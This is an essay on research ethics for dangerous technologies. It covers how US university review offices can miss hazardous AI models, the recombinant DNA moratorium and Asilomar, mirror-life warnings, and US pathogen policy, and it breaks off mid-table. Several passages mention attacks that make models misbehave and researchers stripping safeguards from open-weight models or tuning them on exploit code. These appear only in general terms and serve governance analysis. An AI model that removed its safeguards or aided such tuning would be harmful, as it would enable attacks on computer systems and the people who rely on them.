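# Building an ethical research culture in universities that work on AI and other dangerous technologies

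## What research culture means and who reviews research at a university

An ethical research culture is the set of habits, expectations and institutions that lead researchers to ask whether their work could do serious harm, and to change or stop it when it could. Biologists, chemists and computer scientists have each tried to build one, often after an accident or a scare. They have halted experiments voluntarily, set up review boards and written codes of conduct. Funders have attached conditions to grants, and governments have passed laws. AI researchers began these efforts later. Universities that do AI research have ethics committees, but in the United States these committees may not review a project whose results could hurt a great many people, because of the way universities divide the work of review.

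### Culture and compliance

The Royal Society's *Research culture*, a policy page of the UK's national academy of sciences, gives the usual definition of the term as the "behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms" of research communities. An independent report for UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, adopted those words but acknowledged that the term "remains loosely defined". For dangerous research, it is more useful to define research culture narrowly, as the shared habits, expectations and incentives that govern how researchers behave when no rule or supervisor decides for them.

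Research culture is different from compliance. A laboratory complies if it does what the rules require and avoids what they forbid, and an inspector can check that against a list. Its culture shows in how its members handle questions the rules don't cover.

*Unmet Expectations* (Greene, Relman and Palmer, 2025) describes a "culture of responsibility" in which life scientists follow rules without supervision and also act where rules do not yet exist. Either part can fail. The first failed in three US laboratory incidents in 2014, which might not have happened if staff had properly followed existing procedures, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The second part matters more in AI because there are fewer rules to follow.

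Greene and colleagues also measured how far one group of scientists fell short of its own standards. In early 2022 they surveyed researchers at a leading US university who manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses, and kept 127 responses. They asked how often a typical researcher in the field should consider a given risk, and then how often the respondent did so. Among postdocs, students and staff, 4 of 19 met their own standard for laboratory accidents, and 1 of 24 met it for deliberate misuse. About 70% had received training on accidents, compared with 13% on misuse and 7% on the release of dangerous information. Yet 93% of those asked about information release agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it.

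The subgroups are tiny and come from one university, so the exact fractions deserve little weight. The gap between the duties researchers profess and what they do is harder to dismiss. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports a similar gap from discussions with over 40 Swiss academics. Most accepted duties to society beyond the law, but only a small minority routinely discussed the security side of their work. The academics were also sceptical of formal controls, including codes of conduct.

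*Biosecurity in Emerging Life Sciences Technologies, a Canadian Public Health Perspective* makes the common claim that such a culture can be cultivated but not legislated. But rules can at least expose people to a subject, since accident training was widespread in the American sample largely because it was mandatory. It is much harder to write a rule that makes a postdoc raise a worry that isn't on any list at a lab meeting.

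### Dual-use research

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results, materials or tools to cause serious harm. For example, a virologist might work out which mutations would let an animal virus infect human cells. Public-health agencies could then watch for those mutations on farms and in markets, but someone with bad intentions could try to engineer them into a virus.

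A parallel in AI is adversarial learning, in which researchers attack a machine-learning system with malicious input to make it more robust. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the University of Oxford is revising its ethics review, describes a workshop that discussed the risk of developing "bad" AI to train "good" AI. A group may publish an attack so that developers can repair their models, but until they do, anyone can use the attack to make those models misbehave.

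Almost any knowledge can serve some bad end, so the definition depends heavily on the word "serious". Risky work also doesn't always look risky. Greene and colleagues use the term "dual-use information risk" for cases where publishing or sharing information makes it easier for others to cause harm by misusing biological agents. They note that such work need not involve a dangerous pathogen, and their examples include computer models of viral function.

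### One project, several offices

Suppose a group at a US university wants to predict which changes to a virus's surface protein would let the virus infect a new species. The group plans to collect blood from volunteers, test some of its predictions in the laboratory, work with a partner abroad, and train a model on sequence data that anyone can download. A real project of this kind would go through much the same reviews as this hypothetical one.

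The institutional review board (IRB) reviews the use of the blood samples. IRB is the American name for a research ethics committee, which reviews studies mainly to protect the people who take part. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations known as the Common Rule, requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and university officials cannot approve a study that the board has not approved.

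The laboratory tests go to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a local body that grew out of the gene-splicing debate of the 1970s and reviews work with recombinant DNA and hazardous organisms. They may also have to go to the institutional review entity (IRE), which reviews life-sciences research that might make a biological agent more dangerous, under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, written for the university's staff, lists a change in the range of species an agent can infect as one of the policy's seven dangerous outcomes. Investigators and their institutions are initially responsible for identifying projects for the IRE to review, according to the FASEB *Washington Update*, a bulletin from a federation of US biology societies.

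The export control office is involved because of the foreign partner. Its staff check whether equipment, software or technical data can legally be sent to another country or shared with a foreign national who works in the same building. Export controls generally don't cover findings that a group intends to publish openly, so the office focuses more on shipped instruments than on papers.

None of the offices has a clear duty to review the model. Building it required no blood samples or lab cultures, the data were already public, and the group plans to publish. Yet outsiders could copy and reuse the model more easily than any other part of the project.

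### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule applies, with exemptions, to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. "Research" is broad here and takes in any systematic investigation that aims to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Few AI papers would fall outside that. "Human subject" is much narrower. It means a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

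- obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. It is also private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could easily find out, whose it is.

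A post on an open web forum usually doesn't count as private information. Source code and virus sequences are not information about a living individual. Even a worker whom a laboratory pays to label thousands of images may not count as a human subject, because the labels are information about the images, not the worker. When a dataset does contain identifiable private information, secondary research on it is exempt if the information is publicly available. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with help from experts in data matching. That could bring more datasets under review, but only on grounds of privacy.

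When part of an AI project does reach the board, its members must decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge that may result. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), however, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among these risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. Excluding them is understandable, because a board free to weigh such effects could block a study of policing or drug laws because its members disliked what it might find.

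When a board applies the clause to a study involving a hazardous model, it weighs the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour but ignores the harm that other people might later do with that knowledge. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024) note in *Ethical AI governance* that this puts boards in an awkward position, because they have to balance risks and benefits while leaving out long-range effects.

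The Common Rule gives some consideration to third parties, since it requires institutions to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". Agency heads may also extend some or all of its requirements to research it does not otherwise cover, so a federal agency could in principle send AI projects to IRBs without a new law. But the boards would still be using approval criteria written to protect participants.

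### How a hazardous model can meet no reviewer

Even a simple project can produce a dangerous tool. For example, a doctoral student could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. The student could train it further on published descriptions of software flaws and public code that exploits them, until it can break into systems that the original model could not. The student could then write a paper and release the new weights.

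The data concern no living individual, so the IRB has nothing to review. The project involves no organisms or biological agents, so the biosafety committee and the IRE have nothing to review either. The researchers plan to publish everything openly, which exempts most of it from export controls. Every office could apply its rules correctly, and the paper would still come out without any of them asking what other people might do with the model. A supervisor or labmate might ask, but whether they do depends on the research culture.

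The White House's July 2026 life sciences policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer modelling, according to the text quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It does not prohibit purely computational work, even on software that designs new biological agents, unless "an entity of concern" takes part. The Congressional Research Service interprets the clause the same way in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) and gives a country of concern as an example of such an entity. The clause deals only with prohibition, so a cautious university could still ask its IRE for an opinion on a model. The White House science office will also convene an interagency group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet, but this monitoring does not amount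 to reviewing individual papers.

Most biological models harm nobody, and a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, at which point laboratory rules apply. These are reasonable grounds for exempting computational work from review. But the laboratory rules bind the university's own laboratory and others that depend on federal money, and they don't reliably cover a stranger who has downloaded the model.

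### Committees in Europe

Ethics committees outside the United States do not take their remit from the Common Rule, and Knight and colleagues warn against treating American practice as universal. In Australia, for instance, a key principle of review is that research should have merit and integrity, whereas IRBs get unclear advice on whether to judge these. Kerasidou and colleagues list social value among the principles that guide research ethics committees, and expect committees to weigh risks to participants against benefits to society and future generations.

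The difference may be smaller in practice. Oxford's central ethics committee sets policy and leaves the review of applications to subcommittees. In March 2024 it held a half-day workshop with researchers who build or use AI. Participants broadly agreed that the existing structures were a good basis for reviewing such work, though some worried that committees would be too strict and treat every project involving AI as high-risk. They also discussed how far a committee should assess the wider social, political and environmental effects of research, but found it difficult to turn that discussion into something the committee could act on. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and data access committees may be better placed to judge those effects. Oxford has begun to set up a specialist advisory panel and a register of AI studies.

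Knight and colleagues are more confident. They analysed applications for AI-related research at a single institution and concluded that the existing committee model can effectively support consideration of the ethical issues. But a project with no human participants will often produce no application, so a study of applications tends to miss the work that nobody reviews. It is not clear that their method could have led to a different conclusion about such work. They do acknowledge that research on publicly available datasets is a known concern, and that committees typically approve a project once and then rely on researchers to report on themselves or on participants to complain.

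The EU's AI Act places duties mainly on developers and users of AI systems and, as Kerasidou and colleagues note, does not directly cover scientific research. Funders' policies can cover it directly. UKRI's *statement on research with potential misuse risk* applies to all research the agency funds and expressly includes tools and technologies where they intersect with biology and biomedicine.

### Why universities matter when companies build the strongest models

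Academic review of AI research matters even though companies build the most capable systems and few universities have the computing power to compete. Universities train many of the people those companies later hire, and students learn from their supervisors which questions are normal to ask about a project. In the survey by Greene and colleagues, faculty considered risks more often than junior researchers did, and the researchers regard faculty as an obvious channel for passing such norms on. Academics also publish, partly from conviction and partly because their careers depend on it. When a university group posts a paper with its code, it makes available to everyone a method that a company could have kept to itself, at least for a while, if it was dangerous.

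Academic groups can also work with powerful, recent AI systems. The best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by months rather than years, and a group that could never afford to train such a model can still alter one by adding a skill or removing a safeguard. This limits what university review can achieve, because people outside universities can download the same models and alter them in the same ways. Review is more useful when researchers have found a method that outsiders do not yet know.

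## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: researchers who halted their own work

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, when only a few laboratories had mastered the method. In 2024 another group of biologists warned against creating mirror life, which some of them had hoped to build. No law or committee forced either group to act. Both halts depended a good deal on circumstances that AI researchers only partly share.

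### The letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and multiply it by growing bacteria that carried the plasmid. They mostly used *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. If the altered bacteria escaped the lab, they might therefore live in people and pass the foreign gene to other bacteria.

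Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, then brought a small group together at MIT in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

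- building plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

They urged caution with animal DNA because much of it contains sequences also found in tumour viruses, but they did not ask for a halt to that work. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early the next year, so they had a plan for deciding when to end the pause.

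Berg and colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They were also giving up work of their own. Their letter opens with three examples of what the new technique could do, and signatories had worked on all three.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed" and the first in the history of science. The signatories could not inspect anyone, so "universally" can only mean that no breach came to light. Time's *DOOMSDAY* found one earlier case of self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The physicists kept experimenting and tried to keep the results quiet, whereas the biologists stopped their experiments and discussed the reasons in public.

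### Asilomar and the levels of containment

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. It drew 150 scientists according to the National Library of Medicine, or 134 according to Time, as well as lawyers and journalists. The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to work safely.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the organisers wrote that researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment.

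| Level | Experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Researchers can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | The work creates new kinds of organism, but the evidence suggests no appreciable change in their ecology, ability to cause disease or response to treatment | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
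| Moderate | The work could produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, filtered vacuum lines, bacteria and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The modified organism could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

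Cloning random pieces of mammalian DNA required moderate containment and a weakened host, because the pieces might contain hidden viruses. DNA from a cold-blooded animal usually required only low-risk containment with the safest host available. Once researchers had fully characterised a mammalian piece, they could work with it under looser conditions, which gave them a reason to study the hazard.

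Weakened hosts were a major reason agreement was possible. Participants realised that they could engineer bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory, and they expected these to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". Biologists who accepted the restrictions could therefore expect them to loosen as the tools improved.

Some experiments still had to wait because participants judged that existing containment was not good enough for cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

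The organisers also tried to shape behaviour that the list did not address. The head of a laboratory had to explain the hazards to staff before work began, and all participants were to discuss them freely. Each investigator had to judge whether special circumstances called for more containment than the summary statement suggested, since no classification could cover every case.

### The NIH Guidelines and the local committees

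NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the conference's containment rules as their model. Ornes (2026) explains in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article, that NIH sorted experiments by risk and matched each category to a level of laboratory containment. Scientists had been free to ignore the 1974 request, but NIH paid for much of the research and could make compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants.

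Federal officials could not inspect every laboratory, so NIH required each institution to set up its own committee. These committees became today's institutional biosafety committees. Current rules require each one to have at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderate-risk work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It then appointed a review board of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. In early 1977 the board recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards, and the council put these into a city ordinance.

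NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from 1978 as biologists learned that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared. The organisers of Asilomar had written that future research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

How well the committees work is less clear than how they began. The survey by Greene and colleagues offers indirect evidence. Most respondents had received training on laboratory accidents, the risk that the biosafety system deals with, yet few of the junior researchers met their own standard for considering them. The three American incidents of 2014 also happened despite written procedures. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) adds that human error and equipment failure cause accidents with some regularity even in high-containment laboratories. None of this evidence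 isolates the committees' effect, and there might have been more accidents without them.

Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees, so outsiders can see how much discussion a project received. It has also started a wider review of the system, aiming to base oversight more on the hazard of the work and less on whether it involves recombinant DNA.

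### What Asilomar left out

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes that Asilomar was "incredibly messy and human", though many scientists remember it as proof that they can govern themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Most of the discussion was technical, and nobody talked about whom the technology would affect. According to Campos, the participants started drafting guidelines only after the lawyers raised liability. If he is right, they acted partly from fear of lawsuits, and not only from conscience, as is usually assumed.

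Critics also object to who attended the meeting and what they agreed to discuss. Twenty-five years later, The Scientist described the participants as an "elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Most of those who wrote the rules worked in the field, and they limited themselves to laboratory safety. The summary statement covers risks to laboratory workers, the public, animals and plants, but does not address weapons or who should decide what the technology was for.

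Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Participants found it extremely difficult even to estimate the hazards of ordinary experiments, and The Scientist calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". The participants would probably not have settled questions about biological warfare and the ethics of genetic engineering in the same few days. Without rules, the pause might have collapsed or dragged on.

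This is a good defence of the agenda, but a weaker defence of the choice of participants. The residents on the Cambridge review board were not specialists, and they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. Their example suggests that outsiders could have taken part without preventing the agreement, at least while everyone kept to the question of safety.

Because of that choice, biosafety committees inherited Asilomar's question of whether an organism could escape and hurt someone, but no duty to ask what a stranger might do with the published result. This is a large part of why they can miss a hazardous computer model.

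### How biologists came to fear mirror life

In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers returned to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, the Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. Afterwards, nearly 100 people signed an entreaty that "mirror life should not be created" unless future research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the scientists behind the original warning reported this in Think Global Health.

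Many biological molecules can exist in two versions that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses one version of each, with "left-handed" amino acids in its proteins and "right-handed" sugars in its DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite versions throughout. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

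In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. The bacteria might have made long-lasting drugs or helped explain the origin of life. The foundation awarded a grant, which *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts at $4 million and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts at $3 million. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

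Scientists had already warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, and that anyone who wanted to make them should think about this first. Few took up the warning, because the technology seemed remote. By 2019 chemists were building larger mirror molecules and biologists were learning to assemble cells from parts, but neither group knew how far the other had got. Glass recalled that the meeting in Virginia included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease.

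Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab, who was not part of the project, raised the alarm. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, had begun funding his biosecurity work in 2019. According to Ornes, Esvelt took his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists in the same hope, but none of them could reassure him.

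Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, in which immune cells detect and take hold of an invader, and found that many of them depend on handedness. Glass told Ornes that he started to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

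### Why they judged the risk unacceptable

In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and most of the group had started out sceptical.

Many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions should be able to do the same. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to consume it.

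Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being cut into the fragments that are displayed to immune cells, and have not reliably triggered antibodies. If a whole mirror bacterium evaded the immune system in the same way, it could multiply inside people, animals and perhaps plants. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species.

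Asilomar's remedy, a weakened organism that depends on something found only in the laboratory, would not be enough for mirror bacteria, because someone else could later remove the dependence. Adamala and colleagues therefore thought a mirror bacterium might be made fairly safe against accidents but not secure against misuse. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

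The benefits were modest by comparison, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse work aimed at creating them and recommended steps to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules and most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

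Nobody can test the conclusion directly without building the organism. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The argument depends on several uncertain steps, but an error in the conclusion could be irreversible.

### Who stopped and who disagreed

Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up the year before the warning appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah who had also hoped to help create mirror life, now argues against it. The two authors in Think Global Health write that, as far as their team knows, all research aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. But a summary of a July 2026 strategy by RAND, a US research organisation, in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent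 the Creation of Mirror Life* refers to laboratories that have "articulated the goal" of a viable mirror cell. Both accounts could be true if those laboratories have since dropped that goal.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical uses. Adamala and colleagues also think a mirror organism is at least a decade away, so they and Zhu disagree mostly about how early to act and how much to restrict.

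Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin questions the danger. He argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The scientists who issued the warning concede that the bacteria would have trouble finding some nutrients, but think a lack of predators could compensate. Others point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both.

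Researchers can test parts of this dispute safely, for example by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, has listed such questions and offers grants to answer them. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium, but the evidence on immune evasion is less certain.

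Even people who accept the warning disagree about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, because she thinks getting from there to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make medicines more efficiently. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard the ribosome as a red line, but does not adopt it as one.

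### What institutions have done since 2024

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror-life cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US philanthropy, has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. UKRI has gone less far, adding mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on potential misuse, as Ireland notes. The US federal policy of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms.

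The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 on the science, risks and governance of mirror biology. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international red lines and suggested a dedicated global forum to define them. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened a working group to recommend policies for preventing mirror life.

Most of this is advice. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained to Ireland that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium even on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considered a simple request. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says in the background to a forecasting question that no major international non-governmental funder had yet adopted a specific policy. This seems to conflict with Sloan's announcement, though the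 funders RAND lists, such as Wellcome and the Gates Foundation, do not include Sloan.

GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the Geneva foundation's account of a debate it held at WHO, contrasts the public agencies that funded early mirror biology with the philanthropies that have funded much of the recent effort to raise the alarm. It links these philanthropies to communities concerned with existential risk and the long-term future. People who wrote the warning helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that receives money from Coefficient Giving and Sloan. The fund requested the National Academies workshop and provides the secretariat for Carnegie's working group.

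A small network has therefore contributed to both the warning and much of the response, so fewer groups have reached the same view independently than the number of reports suggests. But the source of the funding is not evidence about whether a mirror bacterium would evade the immune system. Several of the scientists who accepted the warning also did so even though it put their grants, reputations and years of work at risk.

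### What made the halts possible, and what AI shares

Few laboratories could have broken either halt. In 1974 Berg and colleagues knew of "several groups" that planned the recombinant DNA experiments in question. No laboratory can make a mirror bacterium today. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, cited estimates that making one would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

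The strongest AI systems also come from few organisations, because training them takes enormous computing power. An agreement to halt the largest training runs would therefore involve a manageable number of parties. But many people can alter an open-weight model, and an agreement among university groups would not bind them.

Both groups of biologists could also describe what they wanted to stop. Berg and colleagues listed experiments by their ingredients, such as toxin genes and viral DNA, so a student could tell whether a project was on the list. For mirror life, the clearest boundary is self-replication. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note of an expert meeting in January 2025, distinguishes individual mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself. The dispute over ribosomes shows that it is still unclear which work leading up to that boundary should stop.

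AI has no equivalent boundary for general capability, which tends to increase gradually and across many tasks together. Researchers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. But the field could agree on a narrower boundary, such as deferring projects that train a model specifically to break into computer systems, without deciding whether AI research as a whole is too dangerous. This would be closer to what Berg and colleagues did, since their pause did not cover most of molecular biology.

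No company had a product to lose when researchers halted this work. The summary statement records that recombinant DNA had no practical application in 1975, and the drugs people hope to get from mirror biology do not require a mirror organism. Restraint may become harder if that changes. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

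AI companies already sell their systems to many customers, so a halt would immediately cost them revenue. According to GESDA, Adam Day of the United Nations University said at the WHO debate that technologies generally get serious regulatory attention only after markets have come to depend on them. University researchers have less revenue to lose, but their papers and careers depend on the same fast-moving field.

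The biologists who called for restraint also had unusual authority, because they were giving something up. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop recombinant DNA, signed the 1974 letter, and George Church and Craig Venter, who had spent decades on synthetic life, signed the 2024 warning. Some leading AI researchers warn of catastrophe, but others of similar standing think the danger is remote or exaggerated. Prominent biologists dissented too, and the halts went ahead because the people who would have done the work agreed to stop. NIH could later enforce the rules on recombinant DNA through its grants. A public funder can do the same for a university AI group, but not for a company that pays for its own research.

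It also helped that the scientists had other work to do. Adamala gave up mirror cells but still builds synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) described her group's SpudCell in the New York Times. It can compete with mutant versions of itself for food but cannot yet make its own ribosomes. Her 2024 paper treats such progress as one of the steps that could eventually make mirror bacteria possible, so she gave up the goal without stopping all the work that brings it nearer. AI researchers could similarly drop a hazardous application and continue with the general methods, which would be easier than halting completely. But as with synthetic cells, better general methods would make the hazardous application easier for others.

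For an academic AI group, the most practical place to stop may be after the experiment, before releasing the model's weights. Until then, the group can test the model, restrict access to it or delete it, much as biologists after Asilomar could study an organism behind barriers. Once strangers have copied the weights, the group cannot recall them. Researchers can easily recognise when they are about to release weights, and they can postpone the release without the consent of a rival laboratory or a company.

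## Pathogen research: from voluntary codes to a federal funding ban

The biologists who held back from recombinant DNA and mirror life did so before any government told them to. With dangerous pathogens, the United States spent about twenty years asking researchers for similar restraint, first through advice and voluntary codes, then through a series of review policies. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for the riskiest experiments. Surveys from the years just before the ban give some idea of what these efforts had achieved.

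### The Fink report

Until 2001, Western governments worried about the misuse of biology mostly tried to control access to pathogens. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes how their attention then spread to published research. Early in 2001, an Australian study of mousepox raised fears that its methods could be misused, and in the autumn someone sent anthrax through the US mail. George Poste, who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, said biology had to "lose its innocence". He and others warned scientists that if they did not start discussing controls, somebody else might impose much harsher ones.

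In early 2003 a group of 32 journal editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. Late that year a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, released *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report and dated 2004. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine ineffective. It wanted the existing biosafety committees to review such experiments before they began, but stressed that scientists should keep communicating openly.

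The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004 to advise on oversight. In 2007 the board proposed a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. It expected few cases. Investigators would decide whether their own work qualified, and institutions would review only what investigators reported.

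Journals and funders screened for dangerous work and found almost none. Rappert reports that the journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Nature's publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, had flagged three proposals by the end of 2006 and judged that none was of concern on balance.

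Few cases may have been found because very little biology is dangerous enough to restrict. But the United States had put billions of dollars more into biodefence after 2001, much of it into the kind of civilian research most likely to raise concern, so a rise in cases would have been natural. Reviewers also had no agreed way to weigh a future benefit against a possible attack. Several scientific bodies complained in the same years that researchers knew little about misuse. If so, a system that relied on investigators to report their own work would find few cases however many there were.

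### The H5N1 dispute

In late 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might spread through the air between mammals. The advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details.

Forty flu researchers then began a voluntary moratorium. In February 2012 an international meeting at WHO concluded that the papers should be published in full once the organisers had worked out how to explain them to the public. The advisory board reversed its recommendation, and the journals published both papers in full that year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the researchers resumed their work in January 2013.

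The board could only give advice about the text, because the experiments were over and the authors, editors and reviewers already knew the results. The Fink committee had recommended review before such experiments began, and the H5N1 work fell into at least one of its categories, transmissibility. But successive administrations had gone more than four years without officially responding to the board's 2007 proposal.

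### Four policies in twelve years

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern in March 2012, in the middle of the dispute, and three more followed.

| Policy | Research it covered | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Work that makes certain agents or toxins more lethal, transmissible or otherwise harmful | Federal review, with a plan to reduce risks where needed |
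| September 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed agents | A duty on scientists to alert their institutions, which then assess the work |
| 2017 | Pathogens that researchers have enhanced and that could cause a pandemic | Special review before the health department funds a project |
| May 2024 | A wider range of dual-use research, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | One policy in place of the earlier ones, with more studies under special review |

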